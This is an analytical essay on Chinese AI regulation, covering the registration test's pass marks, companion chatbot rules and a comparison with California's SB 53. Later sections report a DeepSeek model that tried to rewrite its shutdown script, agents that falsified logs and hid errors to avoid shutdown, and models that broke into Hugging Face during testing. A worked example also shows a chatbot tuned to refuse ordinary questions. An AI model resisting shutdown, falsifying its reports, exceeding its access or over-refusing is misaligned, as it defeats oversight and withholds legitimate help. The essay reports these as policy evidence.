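The oldest of these regulations took effect on 1 March 2022. It covers recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products people see. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, its operator must register the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of launch and submit a description and a self-assessment. The operator must also report later changes and let users turn off personal recommendations. Officials usually start with a warning. If the company refuses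 to fix the problem, or the case is serious, they can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000).

Rules on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to create or alter text, pictures, voices and video, followed on 10 January 2023. Companies must verify users' identities and label the results, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies that can influence public opinion must register under these rules too. When a customer uses an editing tool to change somebody's face or voice, the company must remind the customer to get that person's consent. The regulation has no fines of its own, so officials punish violations under other laws.

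The generative AI measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to any company, Chinese or foreign, that offers the public in mainland China a service producing text, pictures, sound or video. Officials added an exemption to the final text for systems meant for internal use or research. A company must complete a security assessment and register before launching a service that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes any popular chatbot. If the company later finds illegal output, it must stop the output, retrain or adjust the model, and report the matter. Officials can punish violations under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue warnings and suspend the service.

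Since 1 September 2025, labelling rules have required companies to put a visible label on AI-generated content that might mislead people and a hidden label in the file's data. Platforms that distribute the content also have duties, including adding warnings to synthetic material, as AI Safety in China reported when the draft came out. Penalties again come from other laws.

These rules seem to have led to much of the recent enforcement. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement to labelling and to new rules for particular sectors. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC penalised apps for labelling violations, including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator. A missing label can help someone spread false information, the first danger in Xinhua's sentence,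 but it has no bearing on whether a model is under control.

The amended Cybersecurity Law came into force on 1 January 2026, less than three weeks before Xi spoke. It covers anyone who runs a network in China, and its new Article 20 is the law's first mention of AI. In that article, the state commits to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and security oversight. The article creates no new binding obligations for companies, as AI Safety in China pointed out, so it doesn't require AI companies to do anything before or after launch. The amendments do raise fines for breaching older duties. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the maximum at 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), for operators of critical infrastructure.

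The rules that come closest to addressing loss of control are the final measures on AI ethics reviews, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued in spring 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review risky projects before work proceeds, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Some projects also need a review by outside experts. The list in *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, includes highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at stake, and models that can mobilise the public or guide "social consciousness".

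Ethics reviewers can therefore ask about human control before a product exists. But unlike the registration test, the measures set no pass marks, so a committee could demand strong evidence that people can interrupt a system or accept a brief written assurance that they can.

### The rules on humanlike chatbots

On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other agencies issued the final version of the companion chatbot rules they had drafted in December 2025. The rules took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction to the public. They exempt customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools.

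Before launch, the company must send a safety assessment to the provincial office of the CAC. The assessment must cover training data, emergency procedures, complaints, protection for children and old people, and how many people use the service and for how long. The company needs a new assessment after major technical changes, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores must check that a service has completed this procedure before they list it.

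Most of the duties after launch concern the user's welfare. Companies must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine, and let them leave without the chatbot pleading with them to stay. If a user seems likely to commit suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use other companion services.

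Users also get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins lists the reminder among the measures for people who show signs of addiction, but the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI* describes it as compulsory for all users.

Officials first warn a company that breaks the rules or order it to fix the problem, which can include halting new registrations. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can close the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. Even the maximum, about $30,000, is trivial for a large technology company, so the power to close a service probably matters much more.

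The final text is easier on companies than the draft in some ways. AI Safety in China noted that officials had narrowed the scope, which had covered all humanlike AI. They also dropped a duty to have a person take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user is suicidal, which would have been hard to do at scale. But protection for children became stricter, with the ban on virtual partners and the separate consent rule for under-14s.

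These rules only partly fit the political reading of Xi's warning. The list of forbidden content begins with the usual items, including subversion, separatism and violations of socialist core values. But the rules also forbid companies to flatter users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or manipulate them into harmful decisions. These bans concern how a system treats a user over weeks or months, which a tester can't judge from one answer. They come closer than any earlier rules to regulating an AI system's behaviour, although they address a lonely user's loss of control rather than the operator's.

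### How a company tests its chatbot for registration

To register, companies have to produce numerical test results. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* connects the test to the security assessment that the generative AI measures require. The first full version of the test was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, so some of the companies that take the test helped write it.

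The 2025 standard is formally only recommended. Companies follow it because it supports registration, and regulators can use it as a reference. CSET, which translated the text, says it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts when competition is fierce and companies update their models quickly.

The procedure starts with the training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, a company must sample it, and avoid it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". The company must repeat the check on what it has collected, and filter everything before training. People then review at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the filtered data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

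Companies may train on foreign data but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The standard sets no ratio. Using personal information requires the person's consent or another legal basis, and one item in the sample with neither is enough to fail that check.

After that, the company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month:

- At least 2,000 questions that might lead the model to produce forbidden content, covering all 31 risks on the standard's list.
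- At least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer.
- At least 500 questions that it should not refuse.

The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 or more questions from the large bank. People mark one sample and software marks another, and the model must reach 90% on both. The company also draws at least 300 questions from each of the smaller banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

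Many of the questions a model has to answer are political. They must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", with at least 20 questions on each. So to pass, a company has to make its chatbot discuss China without saying anything forbidden. TC260 had been more explicit in 2024, when it told companies to check users' messages during every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" content.

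The company can do the safety assessment itself or pay an outside agency to do it. Under TC260's 2024 document, the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment, and the person responsible for its legality all sign the report, though one person can sign in two of these roles. The signatures make it harder for senior managers to deny that they knew about a problem.

Once a model is registered, companies must reassess it after important updates, check user inputs for attacks, employ monitoring staff, and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal material.

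### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to launch a general chatbot and uses the smallest samples the standard allows. The example below applies the real limits to invented results.

| Test | Questions | Limit | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content, marked by people | 1,000 | 100 bad answers | 130, fails | 40, passes | 80, passes |
| Forbidden content, marked by software | 1,000 | 100 bad answers | 120, fails | 35, passes | 75, passes |
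| Questions it should refuse | 300 | 15 answered | 24, fails | 3, passes | 10, passes |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | 15 refused | 6, passes | 27, fails | 12, passes |

The first version gives acceptable answers to 87% of the questions that people mark, short of the required 90%. The company could respond by training the model to refuse whenever a subject looks risky. Refusals contain no forbidden content, so the scores on the first three tests improve sharply. But the second version refuses 27 of the 300 questions it should answer, perhaps including ordinary ones about the Tang dynasty or women's health. That is 9%, and the limit is 5%. The company has to train the model to refuse slightly less often, and the third version passes every test.

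Failing one of these tests makes the whole assessment of the model's output "non-compliant" under the 2025 standard. Neither that standard nor the 2024 document requires the CAC to then reject the service. In 2024, TC260 told companies that failed to explain what they had tried and how they planned to meet the requirement, and to state in the report that they had met the requirements only partly. A company hoping for quick approval would presumably fix the model and retest it before submitting anything.

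The pass marks have a weakness, which is that they apply to all the questions together, with no separate mark for each risk. If 50 of the 2,000 questions are about subversion, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5% if it made no other mistakes. It could also pass the refusal test without refusing any of the subversion questions. If that test's bank of 500 questions has the minimum of 20 on subversion, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model can answer up to 15 of the 300 and still pass.

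The CAC seems unlikely to approve such a chatbot, because officials who asked it a few questions of their own would notice the problem immediately. The published percentages are therefore probably a minimum, and companies have good reason to be much stricter about the most sensitive subjects.

### What the 31 risks are

The standard sorts the risks into five groups and requires at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each risk in the other three. The last column gives the resulting minimum for each group.

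| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, privacy | 140 |
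| Failure to meet the needs of specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

Between three and eight of these are political, depending on how one counts. Three plainly are: incitement to subvert the state, harm to national security or the national image, and threats to unity and social stability. The other five in the first group include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many democracies also restrict, along with "false and harmful information" and a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits. Officials could use several of these five against political speech.

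Seven risks concern personal rights, or 16 if we include discrimination. None of the 31 is about catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

So the test is not mainly about politics, at least by number of risks. Discrimination alone gets more compulsory questions than the whole group on socialist core values. But the list of keywords that companies use for filtering must have at least 200 words for each risk in the core values group, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination. Companies can also assign the remaining 870 of their 2,000 questions to any risks they like, and the most sensitive political subjects are a likely choice.

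A few items come close to covering catastrophic misuse. A chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent could fail for promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health. But the test would catch this only if the company had included such a question, and the marker would judge only the text of the answer. The rules don't require anyone to check whether the instructions work, or whether the model could guide a beginner through weeks of laboratory work. Companies must also look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and repair flaws in their software, but these checks mainly protect the model from attackers.

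CSET's translators translated *anquan* in the standard's title as "safety" rather than "security" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, nearly all of which involve bad text or images.

### A clause on deception and self-replication

TC260 did mention the more extreme dangers in the general provisions of its 2024 document. It told companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be careful with AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the risk of people using AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

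Companies had no test to run for any of this, because the assessment covered chapters 5 to 8 of the document and the clause was in chapter 4. A company could ignore the clause and still report that it had fully met the requirements. The 2025 standard omits the clause.

Officials still seem to have been worried about such things after the national standard came out. A few months later, in September 2025, TC260 put more about loss of control into its non-binding framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats that framework as a roadmap for later standards and finds growing concern in it about loss of control. The drafters of the 2025 standard probably kept what companies could already measure. Forbidden answers are easy to count, but in early 2025 there was much less agreement about how to measure whether a model would deceive its operators.

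Still, whatever the reason, after November 2025 a company preparing for registration was no longer even reminded about weapons or self-replication, let alone required to test for them.

The registration system also covers only services for the public, a gap that extra questions could not fill. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a developer's own test. A Chinese model that did the same would not yet have needed to register. The ethics reviews and ordinary laws against hacking could apply at that stage, but the generative AI measures exempt research.

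Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), according to the legal scholar Zhang Linghan, who runs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. In an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Zhang said the regulation depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

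### The comparison with California

California has a law on the subjects that the Chinese test leaves out. In the article that The Star reprinted, Scott Singer said that California requires companies to plan for AI possibly escaping human control or causing many deaths, whereas China's rules focus more on information control and data protection. He said that what OpenAI and Alibaba legally have to test before releasing a model is therefore "quite different".

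The law, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and mainly covers large developers of frontier models. They must publish a plan for judging whether a model has reached a level of ability that could lead to catastrophe, and for responding if it has. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident might involve help with biological or chemical weapons, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to Mills.

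Singer's contrast is accurate about what each system covers, but neither California nor China sets an exam for dangerous abilities. In California, the company chooses its own thresholds and tests, and the state can penalise it for failing to publish a plan or follow it. California's law has no equivalent of the Chinese limit of 100 bad answers in 1,000, so a company could obey it with a weak plan, as long as it published and followed that plan.

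The larger difference is who sees the results. People in California can read a developer's plan and complain that it is inadequate, so outsiders there get more information about the dangers that matter for loss of control. A Chinese company sends its assessment to a regulator who can keep the service off the market, and the public normally never sees it. This gives Chinese officials more power over a launch than California's officials have.

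California law imposes a duty that addresses runaway AI, whereas China addresses it only through guidance and ethics committees. This supports the view that when the Chinese state writes binding rules, it treats control as mostly about content, data and the treatment of users.

It is weaker evidence about Xi's speech. The registration standard dates from April 2025 and developed from a document from early 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and few could act for long on their own. Also, if Xi or Xinhua's reporters had loss of control in mind, the gap in the rules would be a reason to mention it. A leader may have more reason to warn officials about a danger that existing rules don't cover than about one that companies already test for before launch.

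### What companies test voluntarily

Chinese companies can test for more than the law requires, but few publish the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, and nine of those results were available by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

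These figures cover only what companies have published, and some may have tested privately. A company could complete the whole registration test and still be among the 813, because its report goes to the CAC. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the World AI Conference in July, gives a similar impression. It reports that frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own, and that the authorities still focus more on content and information security than on catastrophic misuse or AI that people can't control. If both points are right, companies will mostly test for whatever the regulator asks about.

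Seventeen companies, however, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, according to Longterm Wiki. The most detailed policy came from DeepSeek on 3 December 2026. It named four main risks, according to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek describes loss of control as the risk that people become unable to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, which is very close to what safety researchers mean by the term.

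DeepSeek compares each new model's abilities in these areas with those of its rivals. A model in the lowest tier, L1, is weaker than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can release it after the applicable safety tests. L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but fall short of the leading closed ones. They need extra analysis and safeguards, and an ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the release of their weights. An L3 model matches or exceeds the frontier, and DeepSeek will release its weights only if testing shows that the remaining risk is far enough from a red line.

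Before DeepSeek releases any model openly, it tests the model without the filters that protect its online service. This tests the model's abilities, and it makes sense because anyone who downloads the model can run it without those filters. The company also requires separate approvals for its online service and for downloads, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

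Using rivals as a yardstick is less reassuring. If another company releases a dangerous open-weight model, the ceiling for L1 rises, and DeepSeek can release an equally worrying model with fewer checks. The rationale is that one more dangerous model adds little risk once criminals can already download another. That may be true of help with weapons, but it is less convincing for loss of control, because each new system that resists its operators could cause its own accident.

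About a week before DeepSeek published its policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script during outside testing. It did so in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, ChinaTechNews reported. Registration can miss this behavior because a model that acts this way can still give acceptable answers to thousands of questions about history, privacy and discrimination.

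Chinese academics have found related problems in AI agents. Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile gave ten leading models tasks that they could complete only by doing something harmful. Eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65% of the time, according to AI Safety in China. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. A team around Yang Min of Fudan University found that weaker agents tended to cause harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate. (Yang is also listed among the main drafters of both registration documents, so the people who write the test are not ignorant of these dangers.)

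State bodies are also building more tests. In July 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described an official project aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers. By then, a state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks to its own benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. Neither project gives its testers the power to stop a release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as a general problem in China and the United States, where the people who know most about evaluating models often lack authority over them.

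### What would settle the question

The published rules don't list everything the CAC asks for. Officials could be privately asking the largest developers to test for hacking skill or self-replication, and neither side would have much reason to announce it. A complete registration file for a leading model from late 2026 would be the best evidence. If it contained only the content tests, the CAC would be testing only for forbidden content, as the published rules suggest. If the CAC had also asked what the model could do with its safeguards removed, and set a level of ability at which it would refuse approval, Singer's contrast would no longer hold.

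A single rejection would be almost as informative. If a chatbot passed all four tests in the worked example and the CAC still blocked it because the model had tried to disable its shutdown script, that would show that loss of control had become a reason in practice to keep a product off the Chinese market. No such case is publicly known.

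## Whether the rules slow Chinese AI companies

A chatbot that fails the registration test stays off the Chinese market until its developer fixes it, while rivals abroad keep releasing new models. The New York Times article that The Star reprinted therefore treated regulation as slowing the industry. It described Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu as racing to match OpenAI and Anthropic while obeying more regulations than their global competitors.

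The size of this burden helps in judging what Xi wanted. If Beijing keeps expensive rules while its companies fall behind, it probably cares more about control than growth. If it softens rules after companies show that complying would be expensive, that would support the view that his speech put growth first.

### Zhipu's warning to investors

The best-known complaint comes from Zhipu, whose shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, 12 days before Xi spoke. In its listing papers, the company told investors it could not be sure that officials would always be satisfied with its compliance with the rules on generative AI and deep synthesis. It warned that even an alleged failure to comply could have "significant legal, financial and operational consequences".

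Companies put almost everything that could go wrong into such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Zhipu listed AI regulation seventh in its summary of its main risks, below the uncertain prospects for artificial general intelligence and its dependence on other companies' computing power. In its passage on AI regulation, it named no product that the rules had delayed and did not estimate the cost of compliance.

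The warning didn't put investors off. Members of the public applied for 1,159 times the shares available to them, according to Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. Those shares were initially only about 5% of the offering, so the number exaggerates demand, but international investors also applied for about 15 times the shares set aside for them.

Much of Zhipu's business may also escape the strictest rules. In the first half of 2025, about 85% of its revenue came from models it installed on customers' own systems. The generative AI measures cover services for the public, so a bank that uses a model only for its staff should be exempt.

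### More than 1,200 registered services

The registration figures suggest that the industry hasn't stalled. The CAC had registered 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to its notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total a year earlier was 611, so more services registered in those 12 months than in all the time before.

The table also draws on Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* for February 2026. The November 2025 figures come from *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (2026), a Chinese guide for companies that want to register. The monthly averages are calculated from the totals.

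| Date | Registered services | Average per month since the previous date | Apps using a registered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | | |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 20 | 105 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 31 | 306 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 56 | 955 |

As the last column shows, a company that builds an app on someone else's registered model without changing the model doesn't have to submit a safety assessment. If it trains the model further, even slightly, it needs a full registration. The system is therefore fairly easy for small companies to comply with unless they want to adapt a model.

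The CAC publishes only successful registrations, so its totals don't show how long companies waited or how many gave up. In May 2024 the technology news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% had registered, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

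Subsidies also inflate the totals. Many local governments pay companies that register a model, according to the Chinese registration guide. A development zone in Beijing offers 1 million yuan (about $150,000). Hangzhou pays up to 500,000 yuan, depending on the company's testing and related costs. Xuhui district in Shanghai offers a total of up to 5 million yuan per company. Some companies may therefore register models that few people will use. But the payments also offset part of the burden that critics complain about, at least for companies in places that offer them.

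Some companies launch without waiting for permission. During a 2025 campaign, officials in Jiangsu province found 50 websites and 42 apps that offered generative AI without registering, and gave the companies a deadline to register. In Shanghai, officials opened penalty cases against three websites, but only after their operators had restored AI functions despite an earlier order. Registration hardly delayed the launch for companies like these, though failing to register could lead to orders or penalties later.

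### How long registration takes

The registration guide tells companies to allow one month for preparing data, two months for training the model, and two months for adjusting and testing it before they apply. Developers would have to train and adjust a model even without the rules, so the rules account for only part of those five months. The extra work is mainly checking the data, writing the reports, and building the lists of questions and blocked keywords.

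The company then applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which checks the papers and tests the model. If the model passes, the central CAC asks experts to review it, consults other agencies including the police, and tests it again. A company that fails at either stage has to make changes and resubmit.

Local offices add their own steps. In Beijing, a company has to join a queue and pass a test in person before officials give it the main registration form. Officials in Guangdong ask for 20 test accounts, ten with the company's safety filters and ten without.

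None of these steps has a published deadline. The city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in Guangzhou, sets out the same steps without time limits. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* mentions up to 40 working days, but for the separate, much simpler algorithm filing. AppInChina sells help with Chinese regulation, so it isn't a neutral source.

The best account of the wait is rather old, based on Bit Wise's interviews between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. They described rounds of testing and adjustment that went on until the CAC was satisfied. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, since it can always change the model and try again. Bit Wise concluded that some companies might get stuck in this loop for a long time.

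This explains a disagreement between two scholars whom Bit Wise quoted. Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many companies now only had to file their safety assessments with local officials and didn't need a licence. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators treated registration more like a licence, withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Zhipu's listing papers fit Zhang's description, at least formally, since they said the company's models and agents had needed no regulatory approval. But the procedure in the 2026 guide, with tests at two levels of government before launch, is much closer to what Sheehan described.

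Officials know the process is slow. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the procedure and reduce companies' costs. The CAC has since roughly tripled the number of services it registers each month. It is unclear whether each company now waits less, because applications may have grown just as fast.

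Registration probably slowed Chinese companies most at the start. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes their late start in catching up with ChatGPT to heavy regulation. The first eight approved models, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, reached the public in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. Baidu had unveiled Ernie Bot in March, so the last five of those months may have been partly a wait for permission. Baidu needed the earlier months to build the product.

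Regulation also removed some of Baidu's competition. The lawyers Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023) write in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that on 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, because the apps lacked the licences they needed in China. Chinese developers lost time waiting for approval, but the removals also made ChatGPT harder for their potential customers to use.

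### The Xiaomi crash

The car industry offers a clearer example of officials slowing a product. Chinese carmakers had expected the government to approve certain autonomous driving systems in 2025 and started preparing to mass-produce vehicles with the necessary sensors and equipment, the New York Times reported. Regulators slowed the approvals after three students died in the Xiaomi crash that March.

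Companies had therefore spent money expecting approval, and officials held it back. Of the cases here, this is the easiest to describe as rules slowing companies, but it is also the least relevant to chatbots. The officials were reacting to three deaths on a motorway, and governments in many countries would have done something similar. Because people had already died, the case only loosely fits Xinhua's January instruction to catch problems while they are small.

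It does show that Beijing will accept a delay in an industry it badly wants to lead. China had tested and deployed driverless cars more aggressively than any other country. If a chatbot or an AI agent caused a comparable accident, developers could reasonably expect the same treatment.

### What companies won in 2023

The generative AI measures changed substantially between the draft of April 2023 and the final text of July, which is the strongest evidence that the rules do not greatly slow Chinese AI companies. The table compares the main clauses.

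| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems not open to the public | No explicit exemption | Exempt |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of answers | Answers must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable |
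| Safety assessment | Required before any launch to the public | Required if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden answers | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't repeat them | Retrain the model and report the matter; no deadline |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The change on training data probably helped companies most, because nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are true. Early Chinese models, like those developed elsewhere, relied on open models such as Meta's Llama, whose training data included Reddit and Wikipedia. Both sites contain a lot of material that China censors. The New York Times estimated that the draft would have set Chinese companies back by months.

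The newspaper described the draft as requiring training data to reflect "core socialist values", but in the draft that phrase applied to what a model generates. The difference may not have mattered much in practice, because an official could easily have called a Wikipedia article on the 1989 protests untrue.

Companies have since lost part of this relief, because the registration test now limits how much illegal or unhealthy content their data can contain. That limit is still far easier to meet than a guarantee, since it allows some bad material. Officials tried a stricter approach again in December 2025, with draft rules that would require companies to train companion chatbots only on government-approved information.

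The exemption for systems not open to the public could be worth a lot of money. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimates that businesses and public bodies accounted for 4.7 billion of the 5.3 billion yuan that customers in China spent on large language models in 2024. Many of these businesses and public bodies use the models internally.

Lawyers disagreed about how clear the exemption was. In *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》的五大要点解读*, Chen Xiaoxia (2023) listed a clearer scope as the first of five main features of the final text. But the law firm Covington (2023) pointed out that officials had not defined "to the public" and had defined "provider" broadly enough to include companies that only develop the underlying model. Covington's caution was justified, because a year later people in the industry told Bit Wise that officials interpreted the scope quite broadly and sometimes included products meant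 only for businesses.

### Why officials gave way

Alice Zhu, a partner at the law firm Fangda who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes while officials were still drafting policies. Her account implies that start-ups without such influence have to accept rules that large companies can get changed.

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University gave a more flattering explanation, that China does not want strict rules, "especially hard law", to damage companies' incentives to innovate. *AI Governance Pursues Balanced Development and Security* (Jiang, 2026), which Fudan summarised in English on the day of Xi's speech, describes a balance between development and security as something all countries now want. Jiang's explanation fairly describes what Beijing intends, but a government that wants light rules can still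 produce a slow approval process.

Graham Webster's view explains more of the record. He told the newspaper that Chinese regulators expect AI to transform society and therefore think the state should guide that change. He said they also have to consider whether enforcing their rules could undermine "entrepreneurship and business vitality". This would explain why officials kept the registration requirement but dropped the parts that would have stopped companies from training models at all.

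The 2023 changes therefore support a modest version of the growth reading. Officials gave up control over work inside company laboratories but kept it over what reaches the public. They gave way where the rules would have burdened companies most and where loosening them least threatened the Party's hold on information.

### Chips, money and distillation

Chinese developers say they are behind because they lack computing power. On 10 January 2026, ten days before Xi's speech, leading figures from China's large technology companies and start-ups met in Beijing for AGI-Next, a closed-door forum. Asia Society's *China 5* describes the discussion as unusually frank. One speaker called the contest with the United States a game of "rich versus poor". American companies can use huge amounts of computing power for risky experiments, while Chinese companies need most of theirs to keep existing products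 running.

Another participant put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years at about 20%. He blamed the shortage of computing power, a lower concentration of top researchers, and a culture in which researchers prefer safe results and good rankings to long, uncertain projects. He thought this aversion to risk might be the hardest problem to solve.

Asia Society's account doesn't mention regulation. This is only weak evidence that regulation doesn't matter, because people who need the CAC's approval have good reason not to criticise it, even in private. They had no such reason to exaggerate their own industry's timidity, so what they said about that is more credible.

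Zhipu's accounts support the same conclusion. In the first half of 2025 it spent 1.15 billion yuan on computing services, or 72% of its research budget, up from 17% in 2022. Its entire general and administrative spending in the same half-year was 185 million yuan, about a sixth as much. Some compliance work, such as filtering data and retraining models, would count as research, so the rules could have cost Zhipu more than that total, but it is hard to believe they cost nearly as much as computing.

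American policy has made computing power harder for Chinese AI companies to get. In January 2025 the US government added Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries to its Entity List, which bars them from buying many American goods, or foreign goods with enough American technology, unless the seller gets a licence. The Trump administration later eased the limits on certain Nvidia chips, but Zhipu still warned investors that the US government might stop Chinese companies from renting computing power to train their models. In November 2026 a new US rule went some way towards this by extending the chip controls to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

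Chinese policy has contributed to the shortage too. Beijing has limited purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants companies to use domestic ones. In September 2025 the CAC itself reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. So when a company trains a weaker model because it lacks computing power, Chinese regulation may be part of the cause, even if the rules on what chatbots can say are not.

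Distillation, by contrast, can speed companies up. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This lets the developer copy some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for all the research behind them. Dario Amodei called for a crackdown on this practice. How much of China's progress depends on it is disputed. If much of it does, the gap between China and the United States would be wider without distillation, which could be hiding some of the damage from scarce chips or slow approvals.

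### Why the gap can't measure the cost

People also measure the gap in different ways. In July 2025 Zhipu's GLM-4.5 scored 63.2 on a set of 12 tests, according to its listing papers, and the best rival model scored 65.0. The scores are close, but Zhipu had an obvious interest in presenting tests on which it did well. The best Chinese models in late 2026 are still some months behind the best American ones. The 20% estimate from the Beijing forum was of the chance of taking the lead, not the size of the gap.

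Even a perfect measurement of the American lead wouldn't show how much regulation slows Chinese companies, because other factors also affect the lead. Suppose it is seven months. Shortages of chips and money might add six months and the rules three, while distillation takes away two. But the lead could also be seven months if the shortages added nine, the rules added none, and distillation still took away two.

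The rules also mainly affect launches. A company can train a model, use it internally and sell it abroad while it waits for the CAC. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might therefore launch overseas first or concentrate on business customers. In that case Chinese consumers would get the model late, but China's position at the frontier would hardly change.

A better method would be to compare the same product inside and outside China. Sellers (2026), in *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*, reports that Apple's AI service completed registration in July 2026. Apple had launched it in the United States 21 months earlier, in October 2024. The CAC shouldn't be blamed for the whole delay, because an American company in China has political and commercial problems that Zhipu doesn't have. Foreign companies can register AI products, at least narrower ones. Mercedes-Benz,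 Tesla and Volvo had all registered assistants by the end of 2025.

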